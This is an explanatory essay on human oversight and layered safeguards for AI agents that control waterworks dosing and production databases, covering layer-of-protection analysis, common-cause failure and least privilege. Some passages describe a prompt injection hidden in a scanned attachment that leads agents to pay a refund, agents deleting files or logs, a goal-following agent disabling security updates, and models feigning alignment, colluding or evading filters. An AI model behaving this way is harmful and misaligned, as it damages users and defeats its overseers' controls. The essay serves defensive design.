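# Human oversight and layered safeguards for AI systems that control consequential physical or digital systems

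## What changes when an AI system can act on the world?

Human oversight and layered safeguards are the protections organisations most often use when an AI system controls something dangerous. Human oversight means that a person approves the system's actions, or watches them and can step in. Layered safeguards are several separate protections, each meant to catch what the others miss. Engineers used both on ordinary machinery long before today's AI.

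A consequential system is a physical or digital system that can injure people, destroy property or data, or stop an essential service if it is operated wrongly. Examples include waterworks, hospitals, payment networks and the customer database of a mid-sized company. In physical systems, operational technology (the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes) usually controls the pumps, turbines and valves.

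Most people know AI as a chatbot, which returns text and leaves any action to the reader. An AI agent uses tools and takes actions itself to carry out a task over several steps. It is usually built around a large language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot. Software around the model gives it a goal and some information, then executes the commands it writes, which might query a database, run a script or open a valve. The software returns the result of each command to the model as new input, and the model writes the next command, until the task ends.

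By late 2026, AI agents can do a lot with industrial equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios when the consulting firm Booz Allen tested them in an isolated laboratory. The models took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the network's edge to an industrial control network. Agents are also used outside laboratories. Six cyber security agencies from five countries write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence.

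### A water works and a database

Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks. Too little chlorine leaves germs in the drinking water that can cause disease, and too much makes the water harmful. Sensors measure the flow, the temperature and how much chlorine remains further down the line. Every five minutes, the AI system calculates a new dose and sends it to the dosing pump's controller. The treated water then sits in a tank for some hours before it reaches anyone's tap. An operator on shift can see the dose and the sensor readings on a screen.

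K-water, South Korea's public water company, has run an AI treatment plant at Hwaseong since 2022. According to the company's own presentation, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), its models analyse the plant's data every one to five minutes and set the chlorine injection rate, among many other things. Previously, operators tested the water in a laboratory, looked up past data in a reference table and set chemical doses by hand, taking more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. The models are conventional machine learning models, not language models, and K-water fitted them to one to three years of operating data. Officials of the Tokyo Metropolitan Government recorded that human involvement in the chemical injection rates is "minimal" at the plant, which has 25 employees and can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day. It is less clear how far the technology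 has spread. Shin's slides list 43 plants as established, but Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, presents the savings from expansion to 43 plants as a projection.

Language models are newer to the water sector. In Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* (September 2026), Gigi Karmous-Edwards and five co-authors describe utilities that hear both great promises for these models and warnings against connecting them to critical infrastructure.

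The other example is a coding agent at a company that sells goods online. A developer gives it a task in plain language, such as finding out why the order page loads slowly. The agent reads the company's code, edits it, runs tests and tries again. It also has a login to the production database, which is the live database of customers' orders, not a test copy. The company backs up this database every night. One wrong command can empty a table in under a second, and the backup will not contain orders placed since the night before.

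Two differences between these cases affect nearly every choice of safeguard. A database responds faster than a water works. Engineers also know the range of sensible doses for a water works in advance, but nobody can list all the commands that a coding agent might send to a database.

### From informing to acting alone

An AI system that informs shows the operator that chlorine in the tank is falling. One that recommends also proposes a new dose, which the operator then sets by hand. In both cases the operator controls the dose, so the system's mistakes affect the water only if the operator relies on them.

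The next degree is action after approval. The system prepares the new dose and waits at an approval gate, a point it cannot pass until a person consents. Once the operator clicks "yes", the system makes the change itself. A system that acts under watch changes the dose without waiting for approval, while the operator follows along and can stop it. When a system acts alone, nobody is following at the time, though people may read the logs the next morning or after something has gone wrong.

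*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces autonomy scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea machines to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use today. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or reaches a consequential action, while an observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

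Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. An organisation can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a crude one run unattended. At Hwaseong, for example, fairly ordinary machine learning runs with hardly any human involvement. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent is able to do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little damage. An organisation therefore has to decide both how far a system acts without a person and what it can control. The chlorine system is highly autonomous but can control only a pump, while a coding agent may stop for permission every few minutes and still hold a login that could ruin the company.

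There is steady pressure to require fewer approvals, though. An agent that needs a signature for every step saves little work, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

A single system can also have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could intervene. It therefore makes more sense to assess autonomy for each kind of action than for the whole system. A company might let its coding agent read code without supervision, work on a test copy under supervision, and change the production database only after approval.

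### Why the step from output to action matters

A wrong sentence on a screen has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it, so the reader provides a check that nobody had to design. When software passes the output straight to a pump or a database, that check disappears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) therefore distinguishes three events: the model writes text (output), a planning component adopts the text as its next step (decision), and a tool carries it out with real credentials (action). Each event can have its own control, but if the software runs whatever the model writes, the three become a single event and there is no place left to put a control.

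The most obvious change is that errors take effect immediately. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently edit or delete files, make private data public or carry out unauthorised payments. In each case, the harm occurs before a reviewer opens the log.

Some of that harm is permanent. An "undo" command doesn't always make an action reversible. As Darapaneni and colleagues point out, a sender can recall an e-mail, but people will still have read it. At the water works, the operator can correct the dose in a minute, but several hours' worth of badly dosed water may already be in the tank or in people's kettles. The deleted orders are worse in one respect, because there may be no other copy.

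An AI system can also repeat the same error many times. A tired operator who misreads the reference table sets one bad dose, and a colleague on the next shift may read the table correctly. A fault in the dosing model produces a bad dose every five minutes, or 288 a day, and the same fault would appear at every other plant that uses the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such systems can operate faster than humans can monitor them, so that errors and malicious behaviour go unnoticed.

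Outsiders can also cause the errors on purpose. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a bug report, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an invented case at an Indian revenue office where three agents handle citizens' complaints. One complaint includes a scanned attachment with text that the model can read but people cannot see, ordering a refund of 5,000 rupees. One agent accurately summarises the attachment. A second mistakes the summary for part of the official file and requests the refund, and the third uses its payment tool to issue it. The refund is paid without any component malfunctioning or any person deciding to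 pay it. An attacker could mislead a chlorine system without using language, by feeding it a false sensor reading.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much of the time as possible. It might follow that instruction literally and switch off security updates because they require a restart.

Organisations nevertheless want such systems because they can act quickly. When heavy rain muddies a river, a dosing system that responds within five minutes protects people better than one that takes half an hour. Requiring approval before the system acts can therefore also cause harm, because a delay at a water works can make people sick.

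### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms for a person's role come from the control loop, the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. A human over the loop sets the goals and limits beforehand and reviews results in bulk, without taking part in individual actions. The overseer is the person whose job is to monitor the system and intervene.

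Baum and Laux put the difference between "in" and "on" more exactly. A human in the loop is a gate, because without that person's contribution no output can take effect. A human on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can only interrupt or redirect it. On the older scales this difference is easy to miss. At level five of one well-known version, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The two levels look like neighbours, but consider what happens if the operator has fallen asleep. At level five the dose stays where it was. At level six the new dose goes through. (Neither is safe in every case: an unchanged dose is exactly wrong if the river has just turned brown.)

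For some actions, a person cannot usefully be in or on the loop. Nobody can veto emergency braking in the moment, but an engineer can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand and revise it after reviewing how the car behaved. Baum and Laux class this as an anticipatory kind of on-the-loop control. Darapaneni and colleagues would describe someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance as over the loop, and they note that reviewers in that position see harm to individuals late.

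The terms for human oversight have no settled meanings. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human in the loop" to mean that the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, which is much closer to what most others mean by "on the loop". It reserves "AI in the loop" for systems that only inform or recommend. A buyer whose supplier promises a human in the loop would therefore do well to ask what the system does if that person does not respond.

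Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that human in the loop is the current default. Many expected a move to human on the loop as confidence grows. One, speaking of the energy industry, looked forward to a time when companies could "incrementally release the human".

### Safeguard layers and defence in depth

A safeguard layer is a measure that can prevent, stop or limit a harmful action. Examples include the overseer, an alarm, a restricted login and a backup. Defence in depth means using several layers so that no single failure leads to harm. The six agencies recommend it for agents because any component, whether AI or ordinary software, may fail, and one failure could compromise the whole system.

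It helps to sort layers by what they do.

| Function | Chlorine dosing | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The pump's controller blocks any dose outside a fixed range | The agent's login can read the production database but cannot delete from it |
| Detect | A separate chlorine sensor sets off an alarm | A monitoring program flags commands that touch unusually many records |
| Stop | The operator switches dosing to manual | An administrator cancels the agent's login |
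| Limit the damage | The tank holds suspect water back from the town | Payment records sit in another database, which the agent cannot reach |
| Recover | Staff flush the tank and restore the last good settings | Staff restore last night's backup |

The fixed dose range is a hard limit, a restriction that the AI system cannot change and that something other than the AI system enforces. The read-only login follows from least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Restoring the backup is a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state known to be good.

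The functions depend on one another. An alarm protects people only if someone or something can act on it in time, and the tank gives the operator hours that the database administrator does not have. How to stop safely also depends on the system. A company can cut off a coding agent at any moment and lose only some work, but switching off the chlorine at a water works creates a new danger, so stopping there has to mean changing to manual control or to a dose that staff know to be safe. Recovery is the most limited of the five functions, since it can restore most of the orders but cannot help people who have already drunk the water.

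## How much protection do several layers add together?

Defence in depth began as a military idea, in which an attacker who breaks through one line meets another. Nuclear engineers then applied it to accidents. A nuclear plant has to run reliably in normal operation, and it also needs surveillance and emergency plans in case something still fails (Dung and Mai, 2026, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*). For civil aircraft, the rule is that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*).

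The best-known picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The model shows why several imperfect protections can work well together, but it doesn't measure how much protection they provide. It also makes it easy to forget that protections with a common origin can share a weakness, just as a single bubble in a block of cheese often leaves a hole in two neighbouring slices.

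### Multiplying the layers

Chemical companies needed numbers to decide whether a plant had enough protection. In the 1990s the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed layer of protection analysis with Dow and several other companies, according to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020). Chambers works for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

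An analyst takes one kind of accident and estimates how many times a year something happens that would cause it if nothing intervened. This is the initiating event. For each layer, the analyst then estimates the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer does not work at the moment the plant needs it. Multiplying these numbers gives the expected frequency of the accident:

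accidents per year = initiating events per year × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

If the result is above the frequency that the company has set as its target, the company improves a layer or adds another.

Suppose the AI system at the water works sends a dangerous dose twice a year. The operator misses 1 in 10 of them. The limit in the pump's controller fails 1 time in 100. Behind it is a trip, a separate device that takes dosing away from the AI system and switches the pump to a dose that staff know to be safe. The trip also fails 1 time in 100. (All these figures are invented for the example.)

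2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00002 accidents per year

That is one accident in 50,000 years, from three fairly ordinary layers. Without the trip, it would be one in 500 years. No waterworks will run long enough to check such a figure, so it is only as reliable as the estimates behind it.

The calculation also covers just one cause, and most accidents have several possible causes. Chambers gives the example of an overfilled petrol tank, which can happen because a gauge sticks, because someone opens the wrong valves, or in three other ways. The tank has three layers that each fail 1 time in 10. The three worst causes each lead to 0.000006 explosions a year, and all five together lead to 0.000022. Chambers's target is 0.0000001. An analyst who looked only at one of the worst causes would ask for an extra shutdown system that fails no more than about 1 time in 60. To meet the target for all five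 causes together, that system has to fail no more than about 1 time in 220. At the water works, the sum would have to include causes such as bad output from the dosing model, false sensor readings and mistyped settings.

In practice the estimates are often poor. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven analyses that British fuel storage companies had sent to HSE. Most contained some data that were inappropriate or very uncertain, and only one tested how much changing an input affected the result. Some analysts had also split an initiating event into several parts, given each part its own probability, and assumed that the parts were independent. With this method, an analyst can make the estimated probability reassuringly low simply by splitting the event into more parts.

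### What an operator counts for

The 1 in 10 for the operator is the usual figure in process safety. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* allows a company to assume that a person responding to an ordinary safety alarm reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. To claim more, the company must design and manage the whole arrangement, including the alarm, the person and the valve, to the full standard for automatic safety systems.

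The figure is low because the person has to notice the alarm, decide whether it is real, work out the cause, and take the right action, all in a short time. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, the safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) put the lowest error rate that plants have seen for this at 1 in 10 or a little better. The lowest rate for following a written procedure is about 1 mistake in 100 steps. The consultants also cite older data from nuclear control rooms, where workers had a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with ten minutes and 99% with forty.

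Bridges and colleagues accept even the 1 in 10 figure on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes and explicit instructions, can respond without other people, and can see whether the action worked. Otherwise the plant has to calculate the figure or measure it in drills. They give no credit for a response that requires someone to diagnose a new kind of fault. They also give no credit for operators catching their own mistakes, since the tiredness or bad instructions that caused the mistake are probably still there.

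Some plants have tested the figure. At three chemical companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, supervisors handed operators a card describing an alarm and timed what they did. In 98 drills covering 12 alarms, nobody failed. The average response to each alarm took between 2 and 7 minutes, and the operators had between 10 and 30. If the true failure rate were above about 3%, a run of 98 successes would be unlikely, so these operators look better than 1 in 10. But the card took the place of the alarm. The drills therefore left out whether an operator would notice an alarm in the first place, and an operator holding a card already knows that something is wrong. (How often people catch a machine's errors in experiments is a separate matter, which comes later.)

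The water works operator has hours to respond, and with a good alarm and clear instructions could be given a probability of failure of 1 in 10. Someone watching the coding agent has no time to respond, so their probability of failure is 1, and multiplying by it leaves the overall risk unchanged. The rule about new kinds of fault is also a problem for AI systems in general, because it is much harder to write instructions for mistakes that a language model has never made before than for a blocked pipe.

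*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), a talk to other safety specialists, lists cases where HSE refuses to credit the operator as a separate layer of protection. The operator may rely on the ordinary control system's sensor and screen, use a shut-off device that belongs to another layer, or have other work to do. In the first two cases, one broken part can disable two layers that appeared separate in the analysis.

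### When layers share a sensor

This happened at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, in December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* describes a tank with a gauge that displayed the petrol level in the control room and fed three alarms set at different heights. At 3:05 in the morning the gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing in, so its reading never reached the alarm heights and no alarm sounded. Above them was an independent switch that should have closed the valves automatically. The switch needed a padlock to hold its lever in the working position, but the installers thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off. The tank overflowed at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people.

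Buncefield nominally had three alarms and a switch, but in a layer of protection analysis the alarms would count as one layer at most. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) set out the rule for such depots after the explosion. In a simple analysis, a layer that shares a sensor, an operator or a valve with another cannot count separately. Because the stuck gauge started the accident, the alarms would not have counted as a layer at all in that case.

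The switch failed for a reason unrelated to the gauge. Staff tested it periodically, but after a test they could leave the lever in a position where the switch did not work. A calculated failure probability of 1 in 100 would have applied to a switch with a padlock holding the lever in its working position, which this one lacked.

Engineers can calculate how much protection is lost when layers share a part, usually with the beta-factor model. K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, and *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains it for students. Beta is the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a common cause and therefore hit the other layers as well.

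Suppose the limit and the trip at the water works take their reading from the same flow meter. Both need to know the flow, because an amount of chlorine that is right for a flood is far too much for a trickle. Each layer still fails 1 time in 100, but now 10% of those failures come from the meter. The 0.01 splits into two parts:

- common failures, which disable both layers: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- separate failures, which disable only one: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

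The pair fails if there is a common failure, or if both layers happen to fail separately at the same time:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

When the layers were independent, both failed together 0.0001 of the time. They now do so about 11 times as often, so accidents are also about 11 times as frequent. Almost all of these joint failures come from causes the layers share, even though nine in ten failures of each layer still occur separately.

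Adding a third layer that uses the same meter would help very little. It would reduce the chance that all the layers fail separately, which was already tiny, to 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or less than one in a million, but the 0.001 chance of a common failure would stay the same.

| Automatic layers at the water works | How often they all fail | Accidents per year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
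| Limit and trip, independent | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 50,000 years |
| Limit and trip, same meter | 0.00108 | 0.000216 | 4,600 years |
| The same, plus a third layer on that meter | 0.00100 | 0.000200 | 5,000 years |
| Limit and trip on the same meter, plus a third layer independent of both | 0.0000108 | 0.0000022 | 460,000 years |

The third layer fails 1 time in 100 in both of the last two rows. Adding it prevents 99% of accidents if it has its own sensor, but about 7% if it uses the shared meter.

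Rausand and Lundteigen use a slightly more exact formula, because a hidden fault can build up between tests and a layer is most likely to be broken just before the next one. If λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures, τ the time between tests and β the common share, a pair fails on average

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

of the time. A single layer that fails 1 time in 100 has λτ = 0.02, and with β at 10% the formula gives 0.00111, so the simple version is close enough here. Both versions assume that a common cause always disables every layer. This is right for a shared meter. It is too pessimistic for three separate meters of the same make, where a bad batch might affect two and spare the third.

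Separate devices can fail together, though. They may have the same design or software, or the same technician may have calibrated them all wrongly. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives a beta of 1% to 10% for sensors. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, compared such assumptions with some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed values from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, including 15% for instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, where an industry handbook had used 6%. In the water example, going from 6% to 15% more than doubles how often the pair fails, from about 0.0007 to 0.0016. The new values are rough averages, because the installations differed a lot and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. Hauge and colleagues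 still concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic.

The risk is even greater if the AI system uses the same meter as the two layers. Suppose that once in ten years the meter reads far too high and the AI system responds by adding far too much chlorine. The limit and the trip rely on the same false flow reading, so the dose registers as normal and neither stops it. Only the operator can still prevent an accident, so accidents from this cause alone happen 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. That is 500 times the frequency in the original calculation. If the operator's screen also depends on that meter, these accidents happen once a decade.

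### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

AI developers also rely on defence in depth, and they face the same problem that a shared cause can defeat several layers at once. Dung and Mai compare two extreme cases for ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are fully independent, all ten techniques fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, they all fail together 1 time in 10, so using ten gives no more protection than using one.

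To find out where real techniques fall between these extremes, they took seven techniques for making a model behave safely and seven conditions in which such techniques might fail. For each of the 49 combinations, they used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether the technique is vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | How it is supposed to work | Conditions it is vulnerable to (of 7) |
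|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI system does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
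| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the result | 2 |

One of the conditions is that developers may be unwilling to accept the cost or weaker performance of a safe system. A model's abilities may also become extreme or grow in sudden jumps, or it may learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims. AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude. Further training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Judging an answer may turn out to be about as hard as producing it, which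 is a problem for any technique that depends on feedback. A model may also carry over the wrong lesson from its safety training to new situations.

The three techniques at the top of the table require few resources and fit easily into how companies already train models. But they are vulnerable to the same five conditions, so using all three adds much less protection than three techniques with different weaknesses would. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to the last condition, in which a model learns the wrong lesson from safety training. The most promising pair was debate and representation engineering, which have nearly opposite weaknesses. It is an open question whether developers can get them to work in the same system, but if they can, the pair would cover every condition except the last.

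These are judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, and they ran no experiments. A mark in their table means that a technique could fail in some condition. It doesn't show how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail, so nobody can calculate a beta from it. Some of the marks are also doubtful. According to the table, neither deception nor collusion would make iterated amplification fail, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They do cite some experimental evidence that techniques can fail together. In one study, standard safety training methods, even in combination, did not remove a hidden harmful behaviour that researchers had planted in a model.

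The study also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and other controls around a model, which are most of what protects a water works or a database. It therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion. An organisation that connects a model to equipment should probably count all of the developer's safety training as one layer, however many techniques went into it. A dose limit in the pump's controller works the same way whether or not the model is honest, so it is a much better candidate for a second layer than another round of training.

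The protection added by a second AI model that checks the first is harder to estimate. The second model may well catch some errors, but if both models learned from similar data, they may make similar mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same problem with backup software written by a separate team. They have little doubt that the backup makes a system more reliable overall, but it is very hard to say by how much, and an engineer cannot simply assume that the two versions fail independently.

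### An adversary who looks for the holes

The discussion so far has treated failure as a matter of chance. Critics of defence in depth for AI object that an intelligent adversary will search for an input that gets through every layer, and can use it repeatedly once found. Layers that almost never fail together by accident may then fail together every time. On this view, studying which techniques have overlapping weaknesses doesn't address the problem, because a capable enough attacker can deliberately exploit unrelated weaknesses together. The adversary might be a criminal, a foreign government, or a future AI system trying to get around its own safeguards.

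Even an unskilled attacker can get past several layers by trying enough times. Suppose three independent filters each let through 1 harmful request in 100. Together they let through 1 in a million, but if someone sends 100,000 different harmful requests, the chance that at least one gets through is nearly 10%. A skilled attacker will do better than random guessing, and researchers have defeated layered AI filters in tests.

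Some critics conclude that the effort is better spent on one very strong layer whose safety rests on a simple argument that others can check. Extra layers make a system harder to understand, and attackers can target them. At the water works, an attacker who could set off the trip at will could keep forcing the pump off its proper dose.

One reply is that nobody has a layer that strong for AI models. Dung and Mai argue more generally that no safety technique guarantees enough safety alone, so the choice is between one imperfect protection and several. Weak layers can also help without stopping an attack. They slow the attacker down, and each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice and cut off access. But this only works if someone is monitoring the failed attempts and the attacker needs many of them.

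I think most engineers would say it is better to make the layers different enough that no single trick works on all of them.

Text that fools one language model may well fool another that filters its output. It has no effect on a limit set in a pump's controller, which doesn't read text, so an attacker who wants to change that limit has to break into the controller as well. The objection is therefore strongest against a stack of similar AI filters, and much weaker against a mix of filters, restricted logins and physical limits. The coding agent's database is harder to protect this way than the water works, because much of its protection is software that an attacker might reach from the same network.

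Engineers can also plan for attackers without estimating how often they will succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the design basis threat, which applies to security the nuclear industry's practice of designing for a stated worst case, such as the largest credible tsunami. For the water works, the worst case might be an attacker who fully controls the AI system's output and knows every setting in the plant. Engineers then assign a failure probability of 1 to any layer this attacker could get past, and the remaining layers have to keep the water safe.

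## Which safeguards should work without a person?

A person adds too little protection where harm is fast or severe, so technical safeguards have to provide most of it. They can restrict what the AI system connects to, what its login permits and which commands the equipment accepts. They can also make damage easier to repair.

### Limiting the connection

Engineers usually describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s. It sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American cyber security agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists typical uses of AI at each level.

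| Level | What is there | Example at a water works | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | None, but the readings train models |
| 1 | Controllers for single pieces of equipment | The pump's controller | Small models that spot odd readings or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Screens and supervisory systems for one process | The operator's dosing screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
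| 3 | Systems for the whole site | The archive of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Billing and e-mail | Language models and AI agents |

Firewalls between the levels allow only connections that engineers have listed. Between levels 3 and 4 there is often a demilitarised zone, a small network with servers that both sides can reach, so that no office computer connects directly to a controller. An attacker who steals an office password still has several barriers to cross, though Booz Allen's test suggests that AI models can get through them quickly.

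An AI system that only informs or recommends needs to read data but never to write it. At the online shop, the database can enforce this. If the agent's login is read-only, a command that counts orders works, but a command that deletes them returns an error. Telling the agent in its instructions not to delete anything is much weaker, because the model may not follow them. Read-only access doesn't protect secrets, since an agent that can read customers' addresses can also leak them.

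CISA and its partners encourage plants to push data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the plant's network. A server inside the plant sends each new reading to a server outside, and the AI system works from that copy. An ordinary outgoing connection still carries replies, however, and an attacker may exploit a flaw in the software that reads them. A data diode prevents this by having a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back, even if the software is misconfigured.

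A data diode can't serve a system that sets the chlorine dose, because the dose setting has to get back to the pump. The utility could instead run the model inside the plant's own network, or open a very narrow way in, such as a gateway that accepts one number every five minutes from one sender and discards everything else.

One-way transfer also doesn't stop an operator from typing in a bad recommendation by hand, or an engineer from plugging in an infected laptop on site. The exported data can be a risk too. CISA notes that attackers can use a central store of operational data to plan a more precise attack. A plant may also acquire an internet connection without deciding to, because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that needs one. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without a continuous connection, and to keep the ability to switch off its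 AI features.

### Least privilege in practice

An agent's connection determines which machines it can reach, and its privileges determine what it can do there. Each agent should have its own identity. If ten agents share one login, the company can't tell which of them issued a command, and it can't cancel one agent's access without stopping the other nine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that attackers can steal agents' secret login keys when organisations share the keys or leave them unchanged. A key that expires after 15 minutes is much less useful to a thief, but an attacker who controls the agent itself can use it to request a new key.

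A system should check an agent's permission each time it receives a request from that agent. The agencies describe an invented customer support agent that checks permissions only when it starts up. An attacker breaks into a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent keeps using its old permissions to change customers' accounts. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

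A list of allowed tools narrows access further. The coding agent might have a tool that looks up one order by its number instead of one that runs any database command. The weak point is usually a general tool that someone adds for convenience, such as a command line. An agent with command-line access can run almost any program on the machine, so the rest of the list does little to restrict it.

Limits on rate and spending put a ceiling on the damage:

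largest loss = largest amount per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops it

Suppose an agent can refund up to $50 at a time, ten times an hour, and staff check its work after eight hours. The company can lose at most $4,000 before the check. If the agent could issue a refund every second, the company could lose $1.44 million in the same time. The company should apply the limit to the account that pays the refunds, because some agents can create more agents, and ten agents with separate limits could refund $40,000.

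An agent can also misuse access that it needs. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent installs security updates and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, which record connections to the network. The insider isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The agent's activity logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

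Narrower write access would have prevented this. Another remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the person requesting it have permission. Neither helps if the coding agent has to edit orders to do its job and edits them wrongly.

### Hard limits outside the AI system

An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. A microwave oven won't run with its door open. A chlorine pump can have an interlock that cuts its power when no water is flowing, because the pump would otherwise fill the pipe with concentrated chlorine. Similarly, a database can block the deletion of a customer who still has unpaid orders, whoever sends the command.

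Controllers can also enforce bounds on a set-point, the target value they try to hold. Suppose the pump's controller accepts doses from 0.5 to 5 milligrams per litre of water, and the AI system requests 9. The controller could apply 5, or it could reject the request and keep the previous dose. Rejecting it is usually better, because a request that far out of range suggests that something is broken, and 5 is unlikely to be the right dose either.

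The controller can also limit how fast the dose changes. If the dose can rise by at most 0.5 milligrams every five minutes, going from 2 to 5 milligrams takes at least half an hour, which gives the operator time to notice. But it also delays a correct response when the river suddenly turns muddy.

A trip acts when the reading from its own sensor passes a limit, whatever command caused the change. It then keeps the pump at the safe dose until a person resets the trip. Without the manual reset, the AI system could regain control of the pump and cause the same problem again a few minutes later.

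Some limits need no software. If the pump at full speed can add only 6 milligrams per litre at normal flow, no command or attacker can make it add more unless the flow drops. At a third of the normal flow, the same pump adds 18 milligrams per litre.

CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information. An automatic shutdown that relies on a second language model would therefore be a poor safeguard.

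Someone has to choose hard limits in advance and make them wide enough for the worst day of the year. A five-milligram dose of a treatment chemical may be right when the river is muddy and far too much when it is clear. An AI system can therefore stay within its limits and still send out badly treated water all day.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Whether a dose is dangerous depends on how much chlorine is already in the tank, which a fixed bound ignores. Runtime assurance takes the current level into account. The best-known version is Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, such as an AI system, runs the plant as long as the plant is well inside a safe region. A monitor checks each command before it takes effect. If the command could take the plant too close to the edge of that region,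 the monitor switches control to a simple controller. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the AI system.

Automatic monitors suit tasks where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. Bloomfield and Rushby call these monitors guards and point out that they can often work from a few outside measurements, much as temperature, breathing and heart rate reveal a lot about an animal's health. Engineers define a nuclear reactor's safe region by a handful of pressures, temperatures and flows, without measuring the core in detail.

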